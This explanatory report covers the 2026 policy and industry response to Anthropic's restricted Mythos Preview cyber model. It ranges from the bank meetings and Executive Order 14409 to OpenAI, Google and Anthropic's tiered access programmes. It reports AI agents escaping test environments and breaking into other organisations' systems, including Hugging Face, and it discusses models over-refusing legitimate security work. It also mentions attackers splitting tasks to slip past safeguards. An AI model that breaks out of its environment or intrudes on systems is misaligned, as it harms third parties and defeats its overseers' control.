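Anthropic expected the transition to stronger models to be "tumultuous" and wanted defenders to have a head start. Willison thought giving trusted teams extra time was "a reasonable trade-off". He had begun collecting warnings from security professionals a few days before the announcement, so Anthropic's publicity had not caused his concern. But maintainers such as Kroah-Hartman, who had helped persuade him, were already receiving good AI-assisted reports while Mythos Preview was still secret. Their experience only weakly supports restricting one model, since public models were evidently part of the change.

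Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* called the launch "mostly unsettling" and, like Anthropic, attributed the danger to general improvements in AI. This explanation makes the danger more credible, but it also means one company's restraint can only delay it.

The sceptics did not think the time was worth much. Vidoc argued that defenders should prepare for a world in which attackers already have capable models, and should not wait for an invitation. Fort worried that Anthropic's account would discourage organisations from using tools they could already buy, and would leave a single company in control of an important means of defence. Carlini and colleagues had advised outsiders to start with public models, but that advice got far less attention than the restriction.

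Much of this disagreement depends on which ability the restriction was meant to keep from attackers. The replications concern finding flaws, but Anthropic withheld the model mainly because of its ability to build exploits, which is also where outside tests show its clearest lead. Semgrep's *Mythos* also identifies exploits as the biggest advance, even though Semgrep's own tests were about finding flaws. The replications therefore weaken the case for restriction less than their publishers suggested. Anthropic is partly responsible for the confusion, because its announcement opened with the thousands of vulnerabilities the model had found.

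Such a restriction matters most for attackers who lack skill or time. An expert team could already find a flaw and write an exploit for it with a public model's help, as a security company had done with Opus 4.6 and FreeBSD. Mythos Preview would have let less skilled people skip that work and skilled people do more of it.

Some sceptics also pointed out that GPT-5.5's release had not led to a catastrophe. That is weak evidence about Mythos Preview, because GPT-5.5 rarely achieved full code execution on ExploitBench and its public version had safeguards that CAISI had switched off for testing. Only weeks had passed since the release, and victims may take months to notice an intrusion.

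### The charge of marketing through fear

Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos Preview was "primarily marketing". According to the penetration tester's essay, Schneier called it marketing hype in a video and used AISLE's research as his main evidence. The penetration tester later discovered that Schneier was an adviser to AISLE. Sam Altman also accused Anthropic of marketing through fear. Altman has an interest in the dispute because he runs OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival. He may also know the technique well, since OpenAI had warned about its own unreleased models in December and later restricted its own cyber models.

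The government tests count heavily against the accusation if it means that Anthropic invented the danger. AISI and CAISI had no stake in selling Claude, and both found that Mythos Preview was ahead of its rivals at something attackers need. Anthropic could profit from its warning even if the warning is true.

The criticism can also mean that Anthropic selected true facts for effect, and this version is better supported. Anthropic left the qualifications about the "thousands" of flaws and the oldest examples out of the announcement and put them in the technical post, where specialists found them but most other readers probably did not.

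Anthropic could have withheld the model in April out of either sincere worry or cynicism. Giving up general sales of its best product would be an expensive publicity stunt, but the company also gained weeks of attention and close relations with some of the largest technology companies. The factual dispute would have been easier to settle if more critics had had access to the model. Because of the restriction, Fort had to test other companies' models, and Stenberg received a report on his code but could not try the model on it himself.

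The announcement's effect on public opinion is much less clear. No published poll appears to have asked comparable groups the same question about AI and hacking shortly before and shortly after 7 April, which would have been needed to isolate the effect. Widespread fear of AI hacking in a later poll could just as easily reflect the espionage report of November 2025, the leak in March or a recent attack in the news.

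## Banks, regulators and the White House respond, April to September 2026

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met in Washington with the heads of five large banks to warn them about the model. Eight weeks later, President Trump signed an executive order on testing AI models before their release. By the end of September, six AI companies had signed safety commitments at the White House.

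### The bank meeting

Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) made the meeting public later that week. Bessent and Powell had called it at short notice, though many of the executives were already in town for an industry gathering. Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs attended. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not. Regulators class all of these banks as systemically important, meaning that trouble at one could spread through the financial system.

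Nearly all of this, including the list of names, comes from anonymous sources who spoke to Bloomberg. They said Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Bloomberg reported no specific demands, such as a deadline for replacing old software. Some sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the officials were worried about the financial system and that the meeting was unrelated to Anthropic's lawsuit over the Pentagon's supply-chain label. The Federal Reserve and the banks declined to comment.

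Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, was the only official to speak on the record. Asked about the meeting on Fox News, he said the government was taking every step it could to keep people safe, "including Anthropic agreeing to hold back the public release" until officials had "figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the restriction as its own decision. The accounts could both be partly true, since Anthropic could have decided to wait and also promised officials that it would, but the government was much more involved in Hassett's account.

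Bessent and Powell acted before outside experts had time to examine Anthropic's evidence, which came out the same day, so they must have relied largely on what the company had told officials in private. Anthropic had briefed senior officials and consulted the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, according to *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* by Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School (Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog).

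Shah's objection is to the way the officials passed the warning on. The meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement, so the bankers left without knowing what the law now expected of them. If one of the banks later suffers a serious breach, Shah sees three ways for the warning to resurface in court:

- Shareholders could sue the directors for ignoring a red flag.
- Investors could argue that the bank's public filings left out a risk its chief executive had heard about at the Treasury.
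- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), or a plaintiff borrowing its standard, could call the bank's security unreasonable in light of the warning.

In each case, neither side could show what Bessent and Powell had said. The FTC route looks doubtful because the law governing the FTC largely excludes banks from its authority. The other two routes are untested. Mythos was also prominent in the news that week, so a board that did nothing would have trouble claiming ignorance even if its chief executive had not attended the meeting.

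Shah wants the financial regulators and CISA to agree in advance when to call such a meeting and who must attend. After the meeting, officials would send each bank a confidential summary, which the bank would have to pass to its board's risk committee. He expects officials to object that written records would limit their freedom later. He answers that the banks' lawyers were already writing their own accounts of the meeting, which officials could not correct. He points out that earlier emergency rules, such as those for pipelines after the 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack, followed incidents with a public record. In April 2026 there had been no attack, and the banks could not check the grounds for the warning.

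### Supervisors and banks outside the United States

The Bank of Canada met the country's main banks and financial firms about Mythos on 10 April, and Bloomberg cited a Telegraph report that the Bank of England would meet bank and insurance executives. By 11 May, regulators in the EU had also talked with bank executives, according to S&P Global (2026). Germany's banking association said it was in continuous contact with the finance ministry, the financial supervisor and the central bank about Mythos.

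ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, made the broadest criticism of existing practice. A spokesperson told S&P Global that Mythos had put current approaches to coordinated disclosure and patching "in question", and that these approaches could become "structurally inadequate". The statement did not change anyone's obligations. In November, Project Zero and Anthropic came to a similar view of disclosure deadlines and shortened theirs.

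European banks had to prepare for Mythos without being able to use it. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among the first organisations with access. Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and Bank of New York Mellon later said on earnings calls that they had also received it. A source told S&P Global that eurozone banks still did not have access by 8 May, and the Bank of England would not say whether any British bank did. ING, the largest Dutch bank, was working with suppliers that belonged to Project Glasswing, and UBS of Switzerland was in close contact with technology partners that were testing the model. Such a bank can install its suppliers' patches quickly, but nobody is using the model to search the old software the bank wrote for itself.

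Some American bankers were calmer, including two whose banks could use Mythos. Robin Vince, the chief executive of Bank of New York Mellon, called the model an "entirely predictable evolution of the technology", and Jeremy Barnum, JPMorgan's chief financial officer, described it as part of a trend the bank had long been dealing with.

On 23 June, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks* that the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had warned that such models were only months away and called for a "whole-of-society" response. The forecast was cautious, since AISI had already seen general-purpose models take over a simulated company network. It roughly matched Anthropic's estimate, published three weeks earlier, of when other developers would catch up.

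### The order Trump shelved, then signed

Before the White House settled on a plan, some officials publicly compared it to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that decides which medicines Americans can buy. In late May the White House invited AI executives to the Oval Office to watch Trump sign an order, then abruptly cancelled the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the cancellation to an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted", meaning people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" to get in the way of America's lead over China.

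Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. It kept the system the critics had objected to, but they won a shorter review. The main change Lennett identifies is that the government's maximum early access to a model fell from 90 days to 30. Both versions ruled out mandatory licensing, so the comparison with the FDA was misleading from the start.

The text of Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out a sequence for a developer that chooses to take part:

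1. Federal agencies develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and set a threshold. A model that passes it is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer asks the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

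Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, although press reports often describe them as a period before public release. The order sets no length for the stage in which only the partners have the model, so a developer that followed every step could hold a model back from the public for much longer than a month. The threshold covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was dangerous only in some other way, for example because it could provide detailed information about biological weapons, would not qualify.

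The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, makes the final determination after consulting other officials. The wording does not make clear whether the director sets the threshold, judges each model against it, or does both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both, and objects that nobody outside the agencies could catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models independently, and that the government publish criteria for trusted partners. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, adds that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, and that foreign developers may be reluctant to hand their models to an American spy agency. Keeping the test secret makes it harder for a company to tune a model to score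 just below the threshold, but the order reduces this advantage by allowing officials to share assessments with developers "as appropriate".

The order also contains a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing them. This limits officials' powers under that section but not under other laws, and in the same month the Commerce Department used export-control law to restrict an Anthropic model.

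Much of the rest is about defence. Trump gave CISA 30 days to issue directives for civilian agencies and to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Project Glasswing had started with much larger organisations. Trump also told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers.

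### Gold Eagle

The order gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a vulnerability clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its staff would coordinate who searches which software, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which patches are most urgent. This could relieve the bottleneck in human checking and reduce duplicate reports.

The White House launched the clearinghouse under the name Gold Eagle on 14 July (Charfoos, Reed and colleagues, 2026, *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*), 12 days after the deadline. The White House said Gold Eagle was already receiving information about vulnerabilities and prioritising patches, CyberScoop reported.

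A central collection of unpatched flaws carries risks. Ropes & Gray warns that litigants might later subpoena a participant's vulnerability data, and advises companies to check that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects what they share. The order has no rule on whether the government may use the flaws for its own intelligence work. A software company might reasonably want one, since the NSA helps run the project and also breaks into foreign networks.

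### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework for reviewing models. On 3 August a White House official said they had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials went through the final text with invited companies the next day, but that the White House did not plan to publish it. The official had already told Axios that the documents were unclassified, but that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

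People briefed at the meetings described some of the framework's contents for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A covered model is a closed model with state-of-the-art abilities that poses a risk to national security, but the framework does not clearly define either criterion. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, few employees can use it, and detailed logs record who does. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review. They encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

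A nearly finished model shows reviewers roughly what the public will get. But by then the company may have been using earlier versions for months, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview from February. A review shortly before release would also have come too late for several of the summer's incidents, in which models escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Another Axios *Scoop* (2026), on 9 September, reported that the framework had no process for disclosing such incidents publicly. One person told Axios that the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

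The framework excludes open-weight models, although the executive order makes no such distinction. A check before release would be more valuable for these models than for closed ones, because a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model once it is released. But Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models and are unlikely to submit them to the NSA, so a check would have mainly burdened American developers. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia and an advocate of open models, met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before the framework was presented. Nvidia staff also took part in the August meetings. Axios did not report that Nvidia had asked for the exclusion.

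Fortune (2026) reported that companies outside the meetings did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that people in the industry worried these companies would stay out of a review they knew too little about. It was also unclear whether a foreign government could become a trusted partner. When Axios asked, the EU declined to comment and Britain did not respond.

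On 9 September, 28 organisations used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask Trump to publish the framework. They ranged from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that campaigns for smaller government, to Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group. They accepted that the government might have to keep parts of it confidential, but argued that a framework known only to the largest labs would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers, and that Congress needed to see it in order to write laws.

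Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the records. The first release, in September, was 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out, as screenshots in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) show. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 further records it had found, despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

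The government had to list the records it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government withheld it partly on national-security grounds, saying that disclosure could cause "grave damage", although the official who spoke to Axios in August had implied that it was unclassified.

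Another 28 records are messages in which officials told AI labs which trusted partners could use a covered model before its release. The earliest dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were helping to decide who got early access while still writing the rules. The messages are also the best public evidence that labs took part. The government says it drew the names from confidential customer lists, which suggests that companies proposed their own customers and officials cleared them.

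### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September Trump met AI executives at the White House and published a two-page agreement signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, use its other title, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

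*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight agreed to by companies that train and deploy frontier models. The companies would monitor each model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team would check that these controls work, and an outside auditor would check them again. An independent board committee would receive the results and see that the company fixes any problems.

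Under the August framework, officials examine a model's cyber abilities shortly before release. The Joint Commitment covers a wider range of risks and starts during training, but each company chooses its own controls, and the commitment contains no penalties and gives the government no right to inspect those controls. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start", and the text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law.

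### The dispute over voluntary measures

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) welcomed the agreement as a path towards self-regulation but listed questions it left open. Speed is the most persuasive argument for this approach. The agencies produced a framework in two months, whereas Congress was at an impasse, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said new technology had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete. The eight-year effort to repair the "intrusion software" controls shows how long binding rules can take to fix. Trump's argument that the models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily is weaker, because AISI and CAISI had tested models from several companies, and the companies had just agreed to hire outside auditors.

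Critics who want stricter rules think the measures are too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders said the June order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". After the September agreement, Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between labs would reduce the risks. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before one of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. If that account is right, the first layer of the Joint Commitment depends on the kind of internal warning that OpenAI, one of its signatories, had already ignored.

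Other critics think the measures are voluntary only in name. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote of the order's "fiction of 'voluntarism'" and feared that officials would use the order to influence other aspects of AI, including content. A nonprofit watchdog that went to court over the framework called it a "secret de facto regulatory regime", Law360 reported. Ropes & Gray explains that participation could become mandatory in practice without any new law, because once most large developers take part, courts, customers and investors may treat it as the normal standard of care. A company that stays out would then have to explain why. Large AI companies also depend on the government for contracts and export permissions, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had shown them how much a company could lose by displeasing the government.

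Both criticisms can be right about different companies. A developer with many federal contracts would find it hard to refuse a review, while one willing to annoy the White House would face no penalty under the order. The best test would be what happened to a company that declined to take part. No such case is public, and the framework's secrecy makes it hard to tell whether one exists.

### Which measures began with Mythos

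| Measure | Connection to Mythos | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| US bank meeting, April | Direct, and Hassett confirmed the concern publicly | None reported |
| Supervisors' talks with banks abroad | Direct, since they discussed Mythos by name | None reported |
| Five Eyes statement, June | Unclear | The general improvement of AI models |
| Executive Order 14409 and Gold Eagle | Probable, but the order names no model | Similar models from other labs, and earlier work on federal cybersecurity |
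| Unpublished framework, August | Through the order | Labs' comments on the draft, and the debate over open-weight models |
| Joint Commitment, September | Weak | The summer's escaped agents |

The executive order's timing and design are the main evidence linking it to Mythos. Until April the administration had concentrated on removing AI rules, and Ropes & Gray describes the order as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. The order's early access for trusted partners also resembles Project Glasswing. Charfoos and colleagues likewise think Gold Eagle "seems to be a direct response" to powerful new models, in the plural. By June, however, GPT-5.5 had shown abilities similar to those of Mythos in some tests, and OpenAI had its own trusted-access programme, so another company's model might have led to much the same order a few months later.

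The Joint Commitment has a clearer origin. Mascellino connects its wording about unintended hacking to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond their test environments. Those disclosures described actual incidents, whereas Mythos had mostly raised fears about what attackers might do.

Anthropic's public announcement probably mattered less in Washington than its private briefings. Bessent and Powell summoned the banks on the day of the announcement, so they must have been planning the meeting beforehand. As far as is publicly known, most foreign supervisors and banks had no such briefing and had to rely on Anthropic's posts and the press.

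## Rival labs adopt restricted access, February to November 2026

OpenAI had been vetting security professionals for two months when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It had promised tiers of access in December 2025, in the post that warned about its unreleased models, and it launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Google started a similar programme in September. By November, all three companies reserved some of their models' hacking abilities for customers they had vetted.

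### OpenAI's programme before and after Mythos

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that safeguards against misuse had also hindered honest users, so the company decided to check users' identities. Individuals could verify their own, and companies could request access for a whole team, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could express interest in joining an invitation-only group.

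On 14 April, a week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. It also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests and could analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that no company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The post didn't mention Anthropic, which had just chosen about 50 organisations to receive Mythos Preview.

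The contrast was smaller than it appears from those numbers. Most of the thousands OpenAI admitted got looser safeguards on models that were already on sale. OpenAI first released GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers, and did not say how many. Anthropic kept a whole model from the public, while OpenAI sold its general models to everyone and relaxed the safeguards only for people it had vetted.

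OpenAI clearly did not copy the idea of trusted access from Project Glasswing, but Mythos may have affected the timing of the April expansion. OpenAI is unlikely to have trained and tested GPT-5.4-Cyber in a week, or even in the 19 days after the Mythos leak, though it could have brought the release forward.

### What vetted users can ask for

Misuse classifiers outside the model and training that leads the model to refuse some requests both help prevent dangerous answers. OpenAI's ordinary trusted access relaxes the classifiers. Its Cyber models have also had extra training to make them refuse less.

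OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published on 7 May, compares three levels of access using a publicly documented flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. When asked for a working exploit, the public version of GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a tool that checks whether a site runs a vulnerable version. GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but refused to run the exploit against a live web address. GPT-5.5-Cyber also carried out that request and broke into a test service.

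Nothing in the request showed that the user had permission to attack the address. OpenAI relied on its earlier checks of the user, together with monitoring and limits on approved uses.

In August OpenAI renamed the two levels Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for Red users. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model completed advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several exploits:

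| Model and access | Requests completed (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0 |

Removing the outer safeguards made almost no difference here, because GPT-5.6 Sol's own training led it to refuse nearly everything. Blue users benefit on more routine work that this test did not cover, such as analysing malware. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported a complaint from many defenders that models kept refusing legitimate work, and the table supports it. Even GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only vetted users could access, failed to complete more than two in five of these requests.

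One of OpenAI's August examples was a request for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. In May OpenAI had listed credential theft among the activities its safeguards would still block for vetted users, but such theft is hard to distinguish from legitimate work because a penetration tester might need the same program as a thief.

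### More permissive or more capable?

OpenAI first offered GPT-5.5-Cyber as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) quoted a source who said it was roughly as capable as Mythos. But OpenAI wrote that the preview was "not intended to significantly increase cyber capability" beyond GPT-5.5, and did not expect it to win every test. The public had already been using GPT-5.5 for two weeks, and the preview was essentially the same model with fewer refusals.

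The full version, released on 22 June, did have greater skill. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) compares it with GPT-5.5 on three tests:

| Test | What the model must do | GPT-5.5 (%) | GPT-5.5-Cyber, June (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce known flaws | 81.8 | 85.6 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in complex software and prove them | 63.1 | 69.8 |
| ExploitGym | Turn known flaws into working exploits | 25.95 | 39.5 |

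CyberGym covers roughly the proof-of-concept stage, where GPT-5.5 already did well, leaving little room for improvement. The largest gain was on ExploitGym, where the June version succeeded about 50% more often than GPT-5.5. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview mainly because of its ability to build exploits.

GPT-5.6-Cyber's results in August were more mixed. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, but Sol did better on ExploitBench under the standard limit of 300 steps. Sol also did better on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributed to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter reports. For many tasks, then, the restricted model's main benefit was that it would not refuse them.

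GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. They also built working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. That was more than five times the number exploited in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Linux exploits let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it.

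OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity, the same as GPT-6 Astra, the general model it is based on. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that the outside lab Irregular found the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber was stronger on long tasks with many steps. Neither got past fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own tests. Astra is available to ordinary customers with standard safeguards. If Irregular is right, those customers already have a model with most of GPT-6 Cyber's skill, and restricting GPT-6 Cyber limits access to that skill only as far as Astra's safeguards do.

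### Who qualifies for each tier

A help page from OpenAI, updated after the release of GPT-6.2 in November, sets out the current rules:

| Level | Who can apply | Checks | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | None specific to security work | Help with secure coding, code review and patching |
| Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Identity and intended use; individuals also need a paid plan and a physical security key for logging in | Fewer refusals on several models, for work such as malware analysis and checking patches |
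| Daybreak Red | Businesses | Separate approval, stronger verification and access controls | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and fewer refusals on Astra, for penetration testing and building exploits |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations | A further approval, with connections only from approved network addresses by default | OpenAI's most advanced cyber model |

Approved users must switch on the looser safeguards and may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. Some safeguards remain even in Red.

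The rules for individuals have become stricter. In August OpenAI described both tiers as available to approved individuals. Individuals can no longer apply for Red, though a few may have access as an exception. Blue users get only standard safeguards on Astra and the GPT-6.2 models, so an independent researcher who passes every check can still get the same refusals as the public on OpenAI's best general models. OpenAI says it is working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue users, and in November it widened an early trial to more organisations and individual researchers.

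### Google and Anthropic

Google announced its Fairwind Program on 2 September. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes it as limited access to Google's defensive tools for governments and trusted partners. Four weeks later Google launched a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, and gave it first to defenders in the programme. They received it without its cyber guardrails, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026). *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reports that developers, businesses and consumers would get it later.

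This combined staged release with trusted access, since defenders got earlier access as well as a less restricted model. It also changed Google's emphasis, which had previously been on a small, cheap model for scanning large amounts of code repeatedly. In late October Google added a specialised model, Gemini 4 Carbon, again only for trusted defenders. The Culled Criterion's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber Defense* (2026), an AI-assisted news article, notes that Google measured the published scores with the guardrails off.

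Mythos is more likely to have influenced Google's programme, which came five months later, than OpenAI's. But Google had other examples to follow. It was a launch partner in Project Glasswing, OpenAI's programme was seven months old, and the June executive order had described a stage in which only trusted partners have access to a model.

Anthropic, meanwhile, moved closer to OpenAI's approach with the three levels of access it introduced in October. All three include Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), while the company's generally available models block most cyber work. An article on the South Korean site iNews24, 정 (2026), *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지*, describes who qualifies:

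- Defensive access is for public agencies, companies and universities that monitor networks or analyse vulnerabilities.
- Red-team access also allows simulated attacks, but not work that could cause damage on a large scale.
- Specialized Access is for a few organisations that test the defences of critical systems such as power grids, air traffic and transfers between banks.

By October, Anthropic was taking applications instead of just choosing partners. OpenAI, whose chief executive had accused Anthropic of using fear as marketing, was adding checks to the highest level of access in its own programme.

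### Judging the request instead of the person

Labs that check users' identities must still decide which requests a model should answer at each access level. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, February 2026) proposes basing this decision on what an answer would accomplish rather than on its topic or the user's stated purpose. Most of the team worked at Irregular. They gave three leading models two requests for identical actions with different introductions, and all three models refused one and carried out the other.

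To develop the framework, security experts wrote harmless, ambiguous and malicious requests and rated them while ignoring the stated intent. They then looked for pairs that seemed alike but deserved different answers, and adjusted the categories to distinguish them, which left five dimensions.

One of the paper's examples asks a model to scan a private program for the weaknesses on the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of common flaws in web applications. Linder and colleagues rate its contribution to an attack as minimal. The other four ratings in this table apply their definitions to the same request:

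| Dimension | What it measures | Rating for the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would carry out | Minimal, since it finds flaws but does not exploit them |
| Offensive risk | The likely harm if the user is an attacker | Low for most programs, higher if the program runs something critical |
| Technical complexity | The expertise the answer shows | Moderate, since ordinary scanners find many of these flaws |
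| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | High, since the owner can fix what the scan finds |
| Expected frequency | How often legitimate users ask for this | High, since developers do it routinely |

A company estimates the danger of answering from the harm an attack could do and how much the answer raises the attack's chance of success. That increase depends on the attack's complexity as well as the model's contribution, because expert-level work helps a novice more than information the novice could find with a web search. The value to defenders depends mainly on how much the answer helps them and how often. For the scan, the value is high and the danger is low, so a model should answer.

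If the user also asks for exploits for any flaws found, the contribution rises to "meaningful". If the user then asks the model to find and attack vulnerable targets on the internet, the contribution becomes "full or near-full automation". A rule based on topic would treat all three requests alike. Under this framework, a company can answer the first for everyone, reserve the second for vetted users and refuse the third. Linder and colleagues leave the cut-off to each company because it depends on how much risk the company will accept.

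The framework's main weakness is that it rates one request at a time. The spies in Anthropic's November 2025 report split their attack into tasks that each looked harmless, and Linder and colleagues accept that a company must also watch for patterns across requests. A request's content also can't show whether the person asking for a React exploit owns the target website. Vetting users provides some of that information, so the two methods work better together.

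### Who is left out

*Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026), by a developer who teaches at Université Paris 8, argues that vetted access protects companies that can afford expensive compliance contracts, while the open-source projects they depend on have no such budgets. The projects' maintainers, who can be few, then receive the reports that other people's models produce. Research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which OpenAI cites, found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written more than 90% of the code added in a year.

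The labs have responded by offering maintainers help as well as access. In June OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits founded Patch the Planet, which pays researchers to check findings and patches before they reach maintainers. More than 30 projects, including curl and Python, agreed to take part. An initial five-day effort produced hundreds of issues to review and dozens of accepted patches. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites maintainers and nonprofits to apply for subsidised access but does not guarantee it. In October Anthropic (2026) launched a free service that regularly scans open-source projects with its strongest models.

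Patch the Planet answers O'Shei most directly, because it provides people to do the checking that maintainers lack time for. But 30 projects are a tiny share of open-source software, and a free scan can add to a maintainer's workload if nobody helps with the fixes. Neither scheme helps independent researchers who choose their own targets very much. They can use Blue, but building exploits to prove that flaws are serious, the work that most needs a permissive model, requires Red.

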